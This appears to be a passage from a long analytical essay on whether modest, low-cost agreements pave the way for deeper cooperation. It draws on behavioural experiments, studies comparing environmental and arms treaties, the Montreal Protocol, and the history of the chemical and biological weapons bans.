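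Starting small therefore helped most when people only had to overcome their distrust of one another. When they could gain by cheating, starting small helped in some conditions and did harm in others. None of these experiments shows that succeeding when temptation was low made people resist a much stronger temptation.

### Habits that spill over

People might still pick up a general habit of cooperating and apply it without working out whether it benefits them. In *Habits of Virtue*, Peysakhovich and Rand tried to create such a habit in under twenty minutes. Their 96 subjects first played repeated prisoner's dilemmas. Some met each partner for eight rounds on average, long enough for cooperation to be worthwhile. The rest usually met a partner only once and also gained more by cheating, so most of them learned to cheat. Everyone then played one-off games with strangers.

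In one of these, a person decides how to split a sum of money with someone who has no say. Subjects who had learned to cooperate gave away 22.7 per cent, compared with 9.5 per cent for those who had learned to cheat. The researchers repeated this with 237 Americans online, whose recipients had taken no part in the earlier games. Those who had learned to cooperate gave 27.4 per cent, and those who had learned to cheat gave 16.5 per cent. In another experiment with 122 people, those who had learned to cooperate were also more willing to pay to punish a stranger for being selfish towards someone else. This looks like the beginning of a norm, since the punishers gained nothing by it.

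No group played only the one-off games, so it is unclear whether cooperation made people more generous or cheating made them less generous. The effect was concentrated among people who rely on intuition. All subjects answered three short puzzles that have tempting wrong answers, and the earlier games made no significant difference among those who got all three right.

The habit may not last, either. Peysakhovich and Rand discuss two experiments, by Duffy and Ochs (2009) and by Fréchette and Yuksel (2013), in which people learned to cooperate and then moved to a version of the game where self-interested players could not sustain cooperation. Fréchette and Yuksel did this by changing the payoffs. In both experiments, cooperation after the move fell quickly from its initial level to a very low one. These results strongly support scepticism about carry-over, because people's record of cooperating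 soon became a poor guide to their behaviour once the incentives had changed.

Peysakhovich and Rand reasonably answer that even a brief habit could have a lasting effect in situations that can settle into either cooperation or cheating, depending on how people begin. Such a habit would help with an agreement that the parties are able to keep but might fail to start, but not with one where the temptation to cheat is too great.

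Rules may have a stronger effect than experience alone. Engl, Riedl and Weber (2017), in *Spillover Effects of Institutions on Cooperative Behavior, Preferences, and Beliefs*, had groups of four play two identical games side by side for twenty rounds. In each game, everyone had 20 points to keep or contribute. The experimenters doubled the contributions and shared them equally, so a person who put in one point got only half a point back, but the group gained. One game had an added rule that players who contributed less than a required minimum lost their whole income for the round. The other game had no such rule.

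People who had a rule in one of the two games contributed more in both than groups that had no rule in either. The increase in the game without a rule was roughly 30 to 40 per cent of the increase in the game with one. People still contributed more in a single round played after the rule had ended, even with strangers. They also expected more of others and were more willing to match what others gave.

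When the rule required all 20 points from the start, its effect on the game without a rule stayed the same over time. Other groups voted on their own minimum, which rose over time, and their contributions in the game without a rule rose with it. The researchers then imposed the same rising minimum on groups that had no vote and saw the same pattern, so the rising requirement seems to matter more than the vote. This is the most encouraging laboratory evidence for starting with modest agreements and tightening them.

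However, this experiment showed restraint carrying over only from one costly sacrifice to another of the same size, with the same partners for most of the experiment. Keeping the money was no more tempting in the game without the rule than in the game with it. Under the rule, people had to give up money they would have liked to keep and were punished heavily if they refused. Bans on worthless weapons seldom come with such enforcement.

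Knez and Camerer (2000), whose work Engl and colleagues also cite, came closer to testing whether success at an easy task helps with a harder one. Groups that had coordinated well in a game like Weber's, where nobody gains by cheating, went on to cooperate more in a prisoner's dilemma. But groups that coordinate well may contain more cooperative people to begin with, so the easy game may not have caused the later cooperation. Other experiments in the same review suggest that the effect depends on how similar the two tasks are. People carried lessons between games with a similar strategic structure, but Cason and Gangadharan (2013) found only very modest effects between a competitive game and a cooperative one, even with the same opponents.

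### Whether a small step invites a larger one

Psychologists have studied a related question since the 1960s, using favours instead of games. Freedman and Fraser (1966), in *Compliance Without Pressure*, asked Californian householders to put a large, ugly "Drive Carefully" sign in their front gardens. Only 17 per cent of those with no earlier request agreed, compared with 76 per cent of those who had agreed two weeks before to display a tiny sign about safe driving. Even a request to sign a petition about keeping California beautiful, which had nothing to do with driving, raised agreement to nearly half. Salespeople call this getting a foot in the door, and the usual explanation is that people who have done a small good deed come to see themselves as someone who does such things.

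Agreeing to a small request makes people more likely to agree to a larger one, but the effect is much weaker than the first results suggested. *Fifteen Years of Foot-in-the-Door Research* (Beaman and colleagues, 1983) combined the studies done up to then and found a small average effect. Nearly half of the studies had found no effect or the opposite one. Even if governments behave as people do, then, these experiments give only weak support to the idea that banning balloons helps to ban bombers.

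A good deed can also make people less willing to do another, because they feel they have done their share. Psychologists call this moral licensing. Blanken, van de Ven and Zeelenberg (2015), in *A Meta-Analytic Review of Moral Licensing*, combined 91 studies and found a modest average effect of about a third of a standard deviation. Published studies reported larger effects than unpublished ones, so journals' preference for striking results may have inflated the average. Kuper and Bott (2019) tried to correct for this in *Has the Evidence for Moral Licensing Been Inflated by Publication Bias?* One method left a small effect and another left approximately none.

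Single studies in this area also have a poor record. A much-publicised experiment with 62 students found that pictures of organic food made people more judgemental and less helpful, but later researchers could not reproduce the result (Dolan, 2016, *Replication study fails to find evidence that organic food turns you into a jerk*). Neither licensing nor the foot-in-the-door effect is strong enough to settle whether giving up something worthless changes a person's willingness to give up something valuable.

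A study of climate policy provides better evidence of crowding out. In *Nudging Out Support for a Carbon Tax*, Hagmann, Ho and Loewenstein (2019) told some participants about a mild measure, enrolling households in green electricity plans unless they opted out. Across six experiments, one with people involved in making policy, hearing about this measure reduced support for a carbon tax, which would cut emissions much more. The researchers think the mild measure gave people false hope that the problem could be solved without much cost.

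Support for the tax recovered when participants learned how little the green default would achieve, or when the tax looked less costly, and the default remained as popular as before. This suggests that a government promoting a ban on an unimportant weapon should admit how little the ban does, though diplomats rarely want to do that after years of negotiation.

The climate and driving-sign experiments may have had different results because people had different ideas of what the small step had accomplished. A tiny sign in a window clearly hadn't made the roads safe, so the larger request still made sense, whereas a green default looks like a solution. If that is right, a ban on an unimportant weapon is most likely to crowd out a more valuable ban when the public thinks it solves the whole problem. This guess fits both results, but neither experiment was designed to test it. The climate experiments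 also presented the two policies at nearly the same time, whereas decades may separate a minor arms agreement from a major one.

A small offer can affect the rival as well as the public. In the basic game that Kartal and colleagues ran, receivers tended to honour full trust more often when senders had no option to trust them with less. The researchers suggest that receivers may have taken frequent testing as a sign that people expected them to cheat, which weakened their wish to behave well for its own sake. They also suggest that the more complicated game may have made people think harder about their own interests. Either effect would be a drawback of starting small that the simplest models leave out.

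### From volunteers to governments and companies

The most useful experiment for this dispute would have some groups make a series of agreements to give up something nearly worthless, then sharply raise the temptation to cheat and compare them with groups that faced the high temptation first. It would also vary whether the early agreements included inspection and penalties. None of the experiments above has quite this design. The games with rising stakes but no temptation leave out the problem that makes arms control hard, and the studies of habit began by teaching people to cooperate where it paid them well.

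Even in that experiment, a student might lose only a few euros, while a government might lose a war. Higher stakes could make officials more careful to keep a valuable agreement, or more afraid of being the only side to keep it. Laboratory payments are too small to show which response would be stronger. Experiments can show whether an effect exists and what makes it larger or smaller, but their percentages can't be applied to treaties.

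Cooperation is probably harder in the laboratory than in diplomacy in some respects, because the participants are strangers. The students in Vienna played with each partner for four rounds on average, while rival governments know each other's histories, employ people to watch each other and expect to deal with each other for decades. But the students could see at the end of each round whether their partner had cheated, which states often can't. The games also left out the risk that an inspector might learn too much.

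Governments also decide more slowly than students do. Ministries write papers, consult lawyers and argue over drafts, and the habits that Peysakhovich and Rand created had little effect on people who stopped to think. Such habits would probably matter less in a cabinet committee than in a laboratory. They might matter more inside a company, where staff make many quick decisions under the same rules every day, although engineers' habits won't necessarily determine what the board does when a rival pulls ahead.

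Weber's uninformed newcomers may be the closest match to real negotiators. Officials change posts and governments lose elections, so different people often negotiate the second agreement. If they don't know what happened before, the earlier success may not help them. A permanent secretariat or a good archive could help, provided the parties already want to cooperate.

The climate experiments apply more directly to real treaties, since a government needs the support of voters and officials for one. Participants had nothing at stake when they answered the surveys, and they may change their minds before an election. But they were at least judging public policies, and the small policy reduced support for the large one among people involved in policymaking as well as the general public.

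## What comparisons across many treaties show

Comparisons of real treaties avoid one weakness of laboratory games, because the governments that signed had a good deal to lose. But governments choose which problems to regulate and how strictly, so two treaties with different results usually differ in many other ways too. The largest comparisons cover environmental agreements, which are more numerous and easier to measure than weapons agreements, so they provide only indirect evidence about weapons.

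### How much the arms agreements demanded

Testing whether early agreements led to deeper ones requires a measure of depth. The ideal measure for Downs and colleagues was the share of the possible joint benefit that each treaty captured. Because nobody knows what a perfect treaty would achieve, they instead estimated how much change each treaty required. This works for a treaty that sets numbers, such as a 4 per cent tariff cut, but Downs (1998) later acknowledged in *Enforcement and the Evolution of Cooperation* that it may be impossible for one that installs a hotline.

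Many American arms agreements set no numerical limits. Downs and colleagues list more than seventy that the United States signed between 1959 and January 1993, including several hotline upgrades, a promise to give notice of missile launches and a 1992 agreement on armoured blankets. A long list like this may show that two governments talk regularly, but it does not show that they have given anything up.

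The agreements that did limit weapons mostly left room for what each side already planned. In 1972, the US–Soviet SALT I agreement froze the number of land-based missile launchers. The United States was building none at the time, and the Soviet Union was allowed to finish those under construction. Both sides could still add missiles on submarines. SALT II, signed in 1979 but never ratified, would have cut the number of launchers and bombers but allowed a 40 per cent increase in land-based missiles with several independently aimed warheads. Counting the cruise missiles that each bomber could carry, Downs and colleagues found that the total number of nuclear weapons could have grown by 50 to 70 per cent. They quote the arms control scholar Jozef Goldblat, who saw a "remarkable compatibility" between the treaty's limits and both sides' plans. If SALT I prepared the way for SALT II, it led to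 another agreement that required little change to those plans.

Three agreements from the end of the Cold War look much deeper. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles eliminated a class of weapons, a 1990 treaty cut conventional forces in Europe, and the START treaty of 1991 cut strategic delivery vehicles by about 30 per cent and warheads by about 40 per cent. None set penalties for cheating, so they seem to contradict the claim that deep cooperation needs enforcement. Downs and colleagues considered counting the three treaties as exceptions, but the Soviet collapse made them doubt that the cuts were as deep as they looked. They argued that nobody would measure NATO's achievement by comparing Germany's conduct during the Second World War with its conduct afterwards.

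This point is fair for START, which the Soviet government signed five months before the country dissolved. It is weaker for the 1987 missile treaty, when few people expected a collapse. It may also be a mistake to set aside deep agreements because they followed a political change, since political change may be what usually makes them possible. The sceptical reading is strongest for the agreements up to 1979.

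### Good compliance with little effect

The international whaling treaties are a clear case of good compliance with a shallow agreement. Raustiala (2000) writes in *Compliance & Effectiveness in International Regulatory Cooperation* that, for most of their history, the treaties set the total catch at roughly what the whaling industry wanted. Compliance looked nearly perfect, but whale populations crashed because the quotas were too high, as Chayes and Chayes (1993) note in *On Compliance*. Evidence later emerged that the Soviet Union had falsified its records and may have caught far more than it was allowed. So a member could be tempted to cheat even when the limit was generous enough for most of the industry.

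Compliance can also be accidental. When the economies of the former Soviet states collapsed in the 1990s, their factories produced less pollution, and the new governments complied perfectly with many environmental treaties. Raustiala expected the problem to return when their economies recovered.

The opposite mistake is to dismiss a treaty because its members have broken it. *How Compliance Understates Effectiveness* treats compliance and effectiveness as separate scales, so a rule can score low on one and high on the other. Suppose a treaty requires states to halve their emissions and they each cut them by a third. They have all broken the treaty, but it may have achieved more than one that required a 5 per cent cut, which its members made.

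### Enforcement in fifty environmental agreements

Downs and two colleagues tried to measure the change in behaviour itself. They took fifty multilateral environmental agreements from a United Nations register, all in force and signed by the United States. Thirty-five had no enforcement provisions or mentioned only non-binding arbitration. Five had vague wording about "appropriate action", and ten referred to specific sanctions, fines or enforcement under domestic law.

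The team scored each agreement for depth and for enforcement. The correlation between the two scores was 0.74, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one. Squaring 0.74 gives 0.55, so differences in enforcement are associated with just over half of the variation in depth.

Downs concludes that governments demand stronger enforcement before they accept deeper commitments. That is plausible, but enforcement may also have made some agreements work better, and his measure cannot distinguish between the two. He scored each agreement by how much behaviour had changed since it was signed, instead of how much change the text required. The scores therefore include changes that had other causes, such as economic collapse or the invention of a cheaper alternative.

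The history of a single set of rules can show more about carry-over than a comparison at one moment. According to Downs and colleagues, an international maritime organisation limited the oil that tankers could discharge at sea from 1954 to 1978, but actual discharges were between three and thirty times the legal limit. In 1978 the organisation began requiring separate tanks for ballast water. These tanks were expensive and reduced cargo space, yet almost every owner installed them. Ports could detain a ship without the right certificate, which cost its operator about $20,000 a day.

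The organisation carried over from a weak rule to a costly one, as the hopeful position predicts. But shipowners had not learned to obey the weak rule in the twenty-four years it was administered. They complied once officials could easily check for violations and impose serious losses. Similarly, when European governments deepened their cooperation in the Maastricht Treaty of 1992, they also gave the European Court of Justice more power to punish violations.

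### Starting soft or starting small

Some scholars think that strict enforcement at the beginning prevents an agreement from growing. Downs calls them transformationalists, because they believe that taking part in an agreement changes what governments want. Officials who meet year after year learn about the problem, hear each other's arguments and may come to favour stronger rules than they would have accepted at first. Downs draws four design rules from their work:

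1. Nearly every state should belong.
2. The first duties should be mild, with few targets or deadlines.
3. Changes should need near-unanimous support.
4. Members should handle lapses through discussion and avoid coercion.

These rules complement each other. A government can't be persuaded in meetings it doesn't attend, and a reluctant one is more likely to attend if membership requires little of it, it can block rules it dislikes, and nobody will punish it.

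Fourteen of the fifty environmental agreements had all four features when governments signed them. Another seven began with fewer states and much stronger enforcement, and admitted more members later. On Downs's scale, the median agreement in this second group was 53 per cent deeper than the median soft one. Nearly a third of the soft agreements appeared to have achieved nothing. The difference in depth remained after adjusting for the number of members, so it cannot be explained simply by small groups finding it easier to agree.

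Strict rules did not keep newcomers away either. Membership of the seven small agreements grew by an average of 308 per cent, enough to turn a group of five into about twenty. If the depth scale is taken literally and every member counts equally, an agreement that is 53 per cent deeper than a soft one needs only about 65 per cent as many members to change as much behaviour in total.

This is the most direct statistical test of soft beginnings among these studies, and it counts against them, although more than two thirds of the soft agreements did achieve something. The test is small, and a few tiny groups that grew quickly could account for much of the average growth in membership. Governments may also choose soft agreements for the hardest problems, in which case the problem explains the poor result better than the design does. And because the soft agreements had all four features at once,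 the comparison can't show which feature was responsible. Perhaps mild first duties are harmless and the veto stops them from growing.

Downs prefers to start with few members and demanding rules. France and Germany went ahead with the European Coal and Steel Community without Britain, and he suggests that Europe would have integrated more slowly if they had first designed a community weak enough for Britain to accept. States outside a demanding agreement may join later, when technology or prices make its rules easier to bear. Starting small works better if the group gains members faster than a broad agreement would have tightened its rules.

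It also requires that members benefit while others stay out. Downs warns that a security agreement without the most reluctant states may accomplish next to nothing, and gives the example of developing countries agreeing among themselves to ban missile defence research. A small club without the leading powers may have strict rules and still require little sacrifice, because its members have given up something they were not going to build.

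### The case for a soft beginning

Chayes and Chayes had argued for gradual agreements before Downs published his criticism. They advise negotiators to begin with a "low obligational ante" and raise it as the members gain experience. They cite an agreement on cross-border air pollution that began in 1979 as a general promise to cooperate. Its members added limits on sulphur dioxide in 1985 and on nitrogen oxides in 1988.

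In their account, governments discover some of their interests while negotiating. An American delegation needs a position that several departments can accept, and working one out forces officials to consider long-term interests that daily politics tends to push aside. Once a treaty is in force, civil servants treat compliance as the default, and a colleague who wants to break the treaty has to justify it. A weak treaty could therefore create a routine that later makes a stronger one easier to carry out.

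They also think that countries often violate treaties because they lack the means to comply. Four years after governments signed the Montreal Protocol on ozone-destroying chemicals, only about half of its members had fully reported their consumption. An expert group found that most of the others were developing countries that didn't know how to collect the figures. Threatening them would have done little good. Downs replies that governments also decide how much money and attention to spend on compliance, so a lack of means can be partly deliberate.

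Human rights treaties are Chayes and Chayes's most striking example of a promise that was easy to make but later had serious consequences for governments. Some governments signed without seriously intending to comply. Chayes and Chayes nevertheless credit the treaties with helping to inspire the revolutions of the 1980s against authoritarian governments in Latin America and Eastern Europe. If they are right, citizens can hold a government to a promise it made for show. But those governments faced angry populations, and it is hard to know how much the treaties added. Large protests over a promise about an obscure weapon are also unlikely.

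The legal scholar Jutta Brunnée gave a different reply, which she developed with her colleague Stephen Toope. Brunnée (2003), in *The Kyoto Protocol*, accepts that sanctions can be useful but objects that Downs does not explain how governments come to agree to them. She thinks governments first need shared understandings and rules they regard as legitimate. In her view, governments see rules as legitimate when they have helped to make them and when the rules are clear, consistent and possible to follow. On this account, a soft early stage prepares governments for enforcement, and the correlation Downs found describes agreements only after that preparation is complete.

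Climate agreements seemed to be following this path when she wrote. The 1992 framework convention contained a basic commitment to address climate change. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 added numerical targets for industrialised countries, and in 2001 negotiators at Marrakech worked out penalties. A country that exceeded its limit would lose the right to sell emission allowances, and its allowance for the next period would be cut by 1.3 tonnes for every excess tonne.

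Weak initial commitments had led to agreed penalties within nine years. But the United States, then the largest emitter, had rejected the protocol in March 2001. Canada announced its withdrawal in December 2011, when its emissions were far above its target. The main penalty reduced a country's next allowance, so it could not affect a country that would not have one. In the Paris Agreement of 2015, governments returned to targets that each country sets for itself, with no penalty for missing them. The process Brunnée describes did produce formal enforcement rules, but the countries facing the most expensive limits could still leave.

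### The Montreal Protocol

The ozone layer agreements are the strongest evidence that a weak start can lead to strict limits. They mainly cover chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which industry used in refrigerators and spray cans until scientists found that they destroy the ozone that shields the Earth from ultraviolet light.

| Year | What governments agreed |
|---|---|
| 1985 | To cooperate on research and share information, with no limit on any chemical |
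| 1987 | To cut CFC consumption to half its 1986 level by 2000 |
| 1990 | To end CFC consumption by 2000 and control more chemicals |
| 1992 | To bring the end of CFCs in industrialised countries forward to 1996 |
| 2016 | To cut hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs) by 80 per cent or more over the following decades |

HFCs, which had replaced CFCs in many products, don't harm the ozone layer but are powerful greenhouse gases. In 2016, governments agreed to cut them under an existing ozone treaty to reduce global warming. The treaty already had regular meetings, a system for reporting consumption and a fund to help poorer countries with their costs. This is a very clear case of carry-over, because a new climate treaty would have had to create all of these.

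It is less clear that the later steps were costly, or that they depended on the earlier ones. The economist Scott Barrett, whom Downs and colleagues quote, argued in 1994 that the protocol might have brought little more benefit than countries would have achieved on their own. James Murdoch and Todd Sandler concluded the same year that it recorded cuts polluters were already prepared to make. Downs adds that the major American producers had responded to the scientific evidence by developing acceptable substitutes. Large companies such as DuPont and Allied Signal then had good reason to lobby for an agreement to eliminate the old chemicals.

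These criticisms are convincing about the first cuts. Barrett, Murdoch and Sandler wrote too early to judge the later ones, which reached many more chemicals and countries. They also treat the substitutes as unrelated to regulation. A company has more reason to develop a replacement when it expects governments to restrict the original, and each time governments tightened the protocol, companies could see that more restrictions were likely. The early agreement may therefore have helped to make the later cuts cheap.

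If so, the protocol helped to make CFCs less valuable to governments, and governments did not learn from it to give up something they still valued. By the time they agreed to end CFC use, doing so cost much less than it would have in 1985. The same thing happened with HFCs. Honeywell and Chemours, the corporate successors of Allied Signal and DuPont's chemicals business, had newer refrigerants to sell and supported the 2016 amendment.

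The protocol was stricter than its first targets suggest. From the beginning it restricted trade in CFCs with countries that stayed outside, so a country that refused to join risked losing suppliers and customers. In 1990, at the meeting where they agreed to end CFC use, governments adopted an interim procedure for dealing with violations. They made it permanent in 1992, at the meeting where they brought the deadline forward. Developing countries that break their obligations can lose access to the fund, and Brunnée reports that members gradually became firmer with persistent offenders. Both sides of the dispute can cite this history. Enforcement grew as the treaty required more of its members, as Downs would expect, but those members had already worked together for years.

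The lesson from CFCs is harder to apply to weapons. A country that kept using CFCs gained cheap refrigeration but no power over its neighbours, so its rivals didn't need to keep using them to stay safe. The best substitute for a weapon may also be another weapon. A treaty that made the substitute available would help governments give up the original, but it would also spread the replacement.

### Small steps that create supporters, and small steps that relieve pressure

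Research on domestic climate policy also suggests that early steps work by making later ones politically easier or less expensive. Meckling, Kelsey, Biber and Zysman (2015), in *Winning Coalitions for Climate Policy*, argue that governments should support clean industries before putting a high price on carbon, because this support creates companies and workers who benefit from stricter rules and will campaign for them. Pahle and colleagues (2018), in *Sequencing to Ratchet Up Climate Policy Stringency*, use Germany and California to describe how an early policy can remove obstacles to a stronger one, for instance by making clean technology cheaper.

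Both places are known for ambitious climate policy, so we can learn from them how a sequence succeeds, but not how often. Their early steps also differed from giving up a low-value technology. Governments funded new industries that had a financial interest in the next step, whereas banning a worthless weapon creates no industry and may leave only a few diplomats who want to go further. This may also help explain why the mild policy in the carbon tax experiments reduced support for the tax, since it had not yet given anyone a reason to want one.

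Governments may take some small steps without intending to go further. Dimitrov (2020), in *Empty Institutions in Global Environmental Politics*, argues that governments sometimes create international bodies and deliberately leave them without the power to act. One of his examples is the United Nations Forum on Forests, which governments set up after failing to agree on a forest treaty. Such a body lets them hide a failed negotiation and relieves public pressure for a real policy. This deliberate crowding out would explain why some agreements achieve nothing.

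It is hard to tell at the start whether an institution will be empty. Dimitrov also counts the Copenhagen Accord, the weak climate deal of 2009, as empty, but governments later reused its temperature goal and its system of national pledges in the Paris Agreement. The 1985 ozone convention was almost as empty when governments signed it, since it limited nothing. Within two years, scientists had largely agreed that CFCs were destroying the ozone layer, and the companies that made CFCs were finding substitutes to sell.

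## Case history: poison gas and biological weapons

Governments have twice banned a weapon they thought unimportant and later given up or limited their use of one that mattered more. In 1899 they banned gas shells, which nobody had yet developed, and in the Second World War their armies largely avoided using gas on the battlefields of Europe. In 1972 they banned biological weapons and promised to keep negotiating about chemical weapons, which they banned in 1993. It is less clear what governments reused from the earlier bans, whether they lost anything through the later restraint, and whether that restraint would have happened anyway.

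### From The Hague to Geneva

The parties to the Hague Peace Conference's *Declaration (IV,2) concerning Asphyxiating Gases* agreed not to fire projectiles whose "sole object" was to spread asphyxiating or harmful gases, but only in wars among themselves. They invoked the 1868 declaration against exploding bullets, so the gas ban drew on an earlier restraint that had required little sacrifice. The political scientist Richard Price notes in *A genealogy of the chemical weapons taboo* (1995) that the delegates also reaffirmed the ancient rule against poison without any real discussion.

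Alfred Mahan, the American naval delegate, objected to the ban on gas shells, arguing that future weapons of this kind might prove decisive without causing needless suffering. The United States refused to sign, but a member of its delegation noticed that others were starting to attach "odium" to the refusal. Britain joined only in August 1907, by letter (UK Foreign Office 1907).

The promise did not survive the First World War. In April 1915 German troops at Ypres released chlorine from cylinders rather than projectiles, and soon both sides were using gas every day. Within a week of the first attack, the British war minister, Lord Kitchener, reminded the House of Lords that Germany had signed the declaration, as a newspaper of the time reported under the headline *Asphyxiating Gases*. The ban still gave Germany's enemies a way to condemn its use of gas.

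Price (1997), in *The chemical weapons taboo*, argues that this broken promise did much to make gas disreputable later. The war alone had not done so. According to The Trench's *Before the 1925 Geneva Protocol*, soldiers by 1918 regarded gas as just another nuisance, like rats, rain and shelling. Of the 180,983 British soldiers officially listed as gassed, only 3.3 per cent died. Supporters of gas used such figures to argue that it was more humane than high explosive, although the official lists left out whole categories of victims.

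At the Washington Naval Conference of 1921–22, a subcommittee of experts advised that governments could forbid gas attacks on cities but not on enemy troops. The same day, Elihu Root, a former US Secretary of State, proposed banning the use of gas altogether, using wording from the peace treaty with Germany, which treated gas as already illegal. Root's clause went into a treaty that never took effect, but five Central American states adopted the substance of the clause in 1923, and diplomats at Geneva based their 1925 Protocol on it.

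The ban also came close to not being adopted. Price and Tannenwald report that Charles Evans Hughes, the American Secretary of State, would have settled for the experts' weaker rule if other delegations had resisted. They accepted the stronger rule, which they saw as a restatement of the 1899 promise that would still let countries prepare for gas warfare.

The Washington conference also dealt with aircraft. As with gas, the experts concluded that a ban was impossible, but this time the diplomats accepted that conclusion, even though they could have cited the balloon declaration of 1907. The Trench points out that governments had invested heavily in air power since before the war. An old promise helped to ban gas while governments were still arguing about its value, but the balloon declaration did not restrain aircraft, which they were sure they wanted.

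The demand for a ban came from public fear of gas, not from the 1899 declaration. Chemical companies wanted tariffs and the armies' gas departments wanted budgets, so both had wildly exaggerated the danger, especially in Britain and the United States. The frightened public put pressure on governments to outlaw the weapon. Price and Tannenwald suggest that without this campaign, diplomats might not have discussed gas at all.

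The Geneva Protocol of 1925 still required countries to give up fairly little. It banned the use of gas but allowed them to make and store it. Most governments reserved the right to reply in kind, so the Protocol was in effect a promise not to use gas first. At Poland's suggestion, the ban also covered bacteriological weapons, which had played almost no part in the First World War. Even so, the US Senate would not approve the Protocol. Senator David Reed complained that it would make Americans blow up enemies whom they could have blinded for an hour with gas. The United States did not ratify it until 1975.

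### Why armies in Europe did not use gas

If this sequence led states to forgo a valuable weapon, it did so in the Second World War. Germany murdered vast numbers of people with gas in its camps, and Japan used gas in China, but neither Germany nor the Allies used it in battle in Europe. According to Price and Tannenwald, historians mostly agree on three reasons. Each side had warned that it would retaliate, governments and the public found gas abhorrent, and armies were not ready to use it. Historians disagree about how much each reason mattered.

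Fear of retaliation mattered a great deal, since both sides had large stocks of gas. Only Germany had nerve agents, but its experts wrongly believed that the Allies probably had them too. Omar Bradley, who commanded the American ground forces on D-Day, later wrote that even a light sprinkling of gas on Omaha Beach could have made his men lose their foothold, so Germany may have given up a significant military advantage by not using it.

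But the threat of retaliation did not stop either side from bombing cities and sinking merchant ships, so it can't easily explain on its own why they held back from using gas. Price and Tannenwald think the United States faced no threat of chemical retaliation in the Pacific, and that gas would have been enormously effective against Japanese troops in caves and tunnels. The United States still did not use it. It had not ratified the Protocol, so it wasn't just obeying a treaty. However, President Roosevelt firmly opposed gas, and American restraint began to weaken after he died in April 1945, so what looks like a taboo may partly have been his own conviction.

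Another explanation is that gas was a poor weapon. It drifted with the wind, burdened supply lines and poisoned ground that an attacking army needed to cross. Soldiers could also protect themselves against it better than against most other new weapons. But military staffs judged it useful many times and never agreed that it was useless. If they had, the restraint of 1939–45 would be another example of states giving up a weapon they did not want.

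*Which Norms Matter* (Legro, 1997) puts more weight on military culture, an armed service's settled beliefs about how wars should be fought. It compares gas with submarine attacks on merchant ships and the bombing of civilians. Navies soon broke a clear and recent rule against sinking merchant ships without warning, while the less exact rule against gas lasted. In Legro's account, most armies disliked gas because it did not suit the way they planned to fight, so they never prepared to use it on a large scale. German submariners, by contrast, had trained for attacks on shipping.

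The submarine case counts against the view that a well-drafted early agreement will hold under pressure. On gas, Price argues that the lack of preparation itself needs explaining. He cites a post-war German account in which the legal ban was one reason officials gave gas a low priority when they allocated resources. The early agreements seem most likely to have mattered in this way, by giving officials a reason to spend money on something else years before any general had to decide whether to use gas. The effect is modest, and it might not have lasted if one side had become sure that gas would win the war.

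Price concedes that such luck played a large part. In BackStory's *Rules of Engagement*, he also attributes the taboo's strength more to history than to international law. Once the war had passed without gas, people treated its absence as a reason to condemn gas. At a US Senate hearing in 1990, someone remarked that even Hitler had not used chemical weapons, though nobody present knew why.

The restraint was much weaker when the victims could not retaliate in kind. Italy gassed Ethiopians in 1935–36, and Iraq gassed Iranians and its own Kurdish citizens in the 1980s. Research described in War on the Rocks adds less familiar cases, such as Turkey's suppression of the Dersim rebellion in 1937–38, and finds that states have often used gas against civilians who supported insurgents. This pattern fits the view that fear of retaliation explains the restraint, but the United States used no lethal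 gas in Korea or Vietnam, where it had little reason to fear chemical retaliation.

After the large sarin attack in Syria in 2013, Price (2013) argued in *Taboo or Not Taboo* that the outcry had reinforced the norm against gas and that both sides' denials showed how unacceptable gas had become. This argument is hard to prove wrong because it counts both obedience and violation as support. But Price does have one good piece of evidence that the taboo changed what governments were willing to say in public, even where it did not change what they did. In 1915 Germany openly defended gas as no crueller than artillery. Iraq denied using it until the last year of its war with Iran, and then claimed a right of self-defence without ever arguing that gas was humane.

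### Biological weapons first, chemical weapons later

The second sequence comes closer to a deliberate test of the idea that governments should start with the easy case. In August 1968 Britain proposed to the disarmament committee in Geneva that governments ban biological weapons at once and leave chemical weapons for later. Several armies held stocks of gas to deter others from using it, and would not give them up without inspections. Hardly anyone had used germs in war or planned to depend on them, and Britain had abandoned its own offensive biological programme in the 1950s. Britain admitted that nobody knew how to verify a biological ban, but thought this acceptable because there was so little to gain by cheating.

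The Soviet Union and its allies objected, as did many non-aligned countries, including Sweden. The Geneva Protocol had covered both kinds of weapon, and they wanted to keep them together. The critics argued that if governments banned biological weapons first, which was easier, they would lose interest in the harder task of banning chemical weapons (crowding out). They also feared that gas might come to look more acceptable because the new treaty had left it out, a permissive effect of the kind Price and Tannenwald later described. This was a practical concern, because American forces were using tear gas and defoliants in Vietnam and the US government denied that this was chemical warfare. In August 1970 the committee's twelve non-aligned members jointly insisted that the two bans belonged together.

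By then the United States had already renounced biological weapons unilaterally. President Nixon announced the decision in November 1969 and limited American research to defence. Three months later he extended the policy to toxins, which are poisons produced by living things. His officials had concluded that germs were too slow and unpredictable to be much use in battle, and that nuclear weapons already deterred biological attacks. Germ weapons were also cheap. If the United States made them look useful, poorer countries might copy it and gain a way to kill on a scale that only nuclear powers could match. Nixon had political reasons as well, since he was facing criticism over the Vietnam War and over an army nerve gas test in Utah that had apparently killed thousands of sheep.

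William Safire, then a White House speechwriter, recalled Nixon saying privately that the United States would never use germs and would answer a germ attack with nuclear weapons. This is good evidence that Nixon thought he was giving up little by renouncing biological weapons. It is less clear that his advisers agreed. Large field trials in the 1960s had suggested that biological weapons could work over wide areas, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted to keep the ability to make them.

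In March 1971 the Soviet Union dropped its objection to a separate biological treaty, which opened for signature in April 1972. The Biological Weapons Convention was the first treaty to ban an entire class of weapons, including their development and storage. Article IX was a concession to those who had feared that a separate treaty would delay a ban on chemical weapons. In it, each party affirmed the goal of such a ban and undertook to continue negotiating in good faith towards "early agreement". The article set no deadline or penalty.

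### The twenty-one years before the chemical treaty

Negotiators did not reach an early agreement on chemical weapons. The United States and the Soviet Union discussed a joint proposal in 1974 and began talks in 1977, but these lapsed in 1980 as relations worsened. The Geneva committee set up a working group on chemical weapons that same year. In 1984 the United States proposed a draft treaty that allowed inspections at very short notice, which the Soviet Union rejected. The Soviet Union kept making chemical weapons until 1987. The United States had stopped in 1969 but started again in December 1987, and in the meantime Iraq had built and used its own chemical arsenal.

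Disagreement over inspection blocked a chemical treaty throughout, and it already existed when Britain proposed a separate biological ban in 1968. The Soviet Union would not let foreigners into its military sites, and the United States would not give up its gas without that access. The two-decade wait for a chemical treaty seems to support the people who objected to Britain's proposal, but if they had won, governments would most likely have spent those two decades with neither treaty. No one has produced good evidence that the biological ban weakened anyone's wish to deal with gas.

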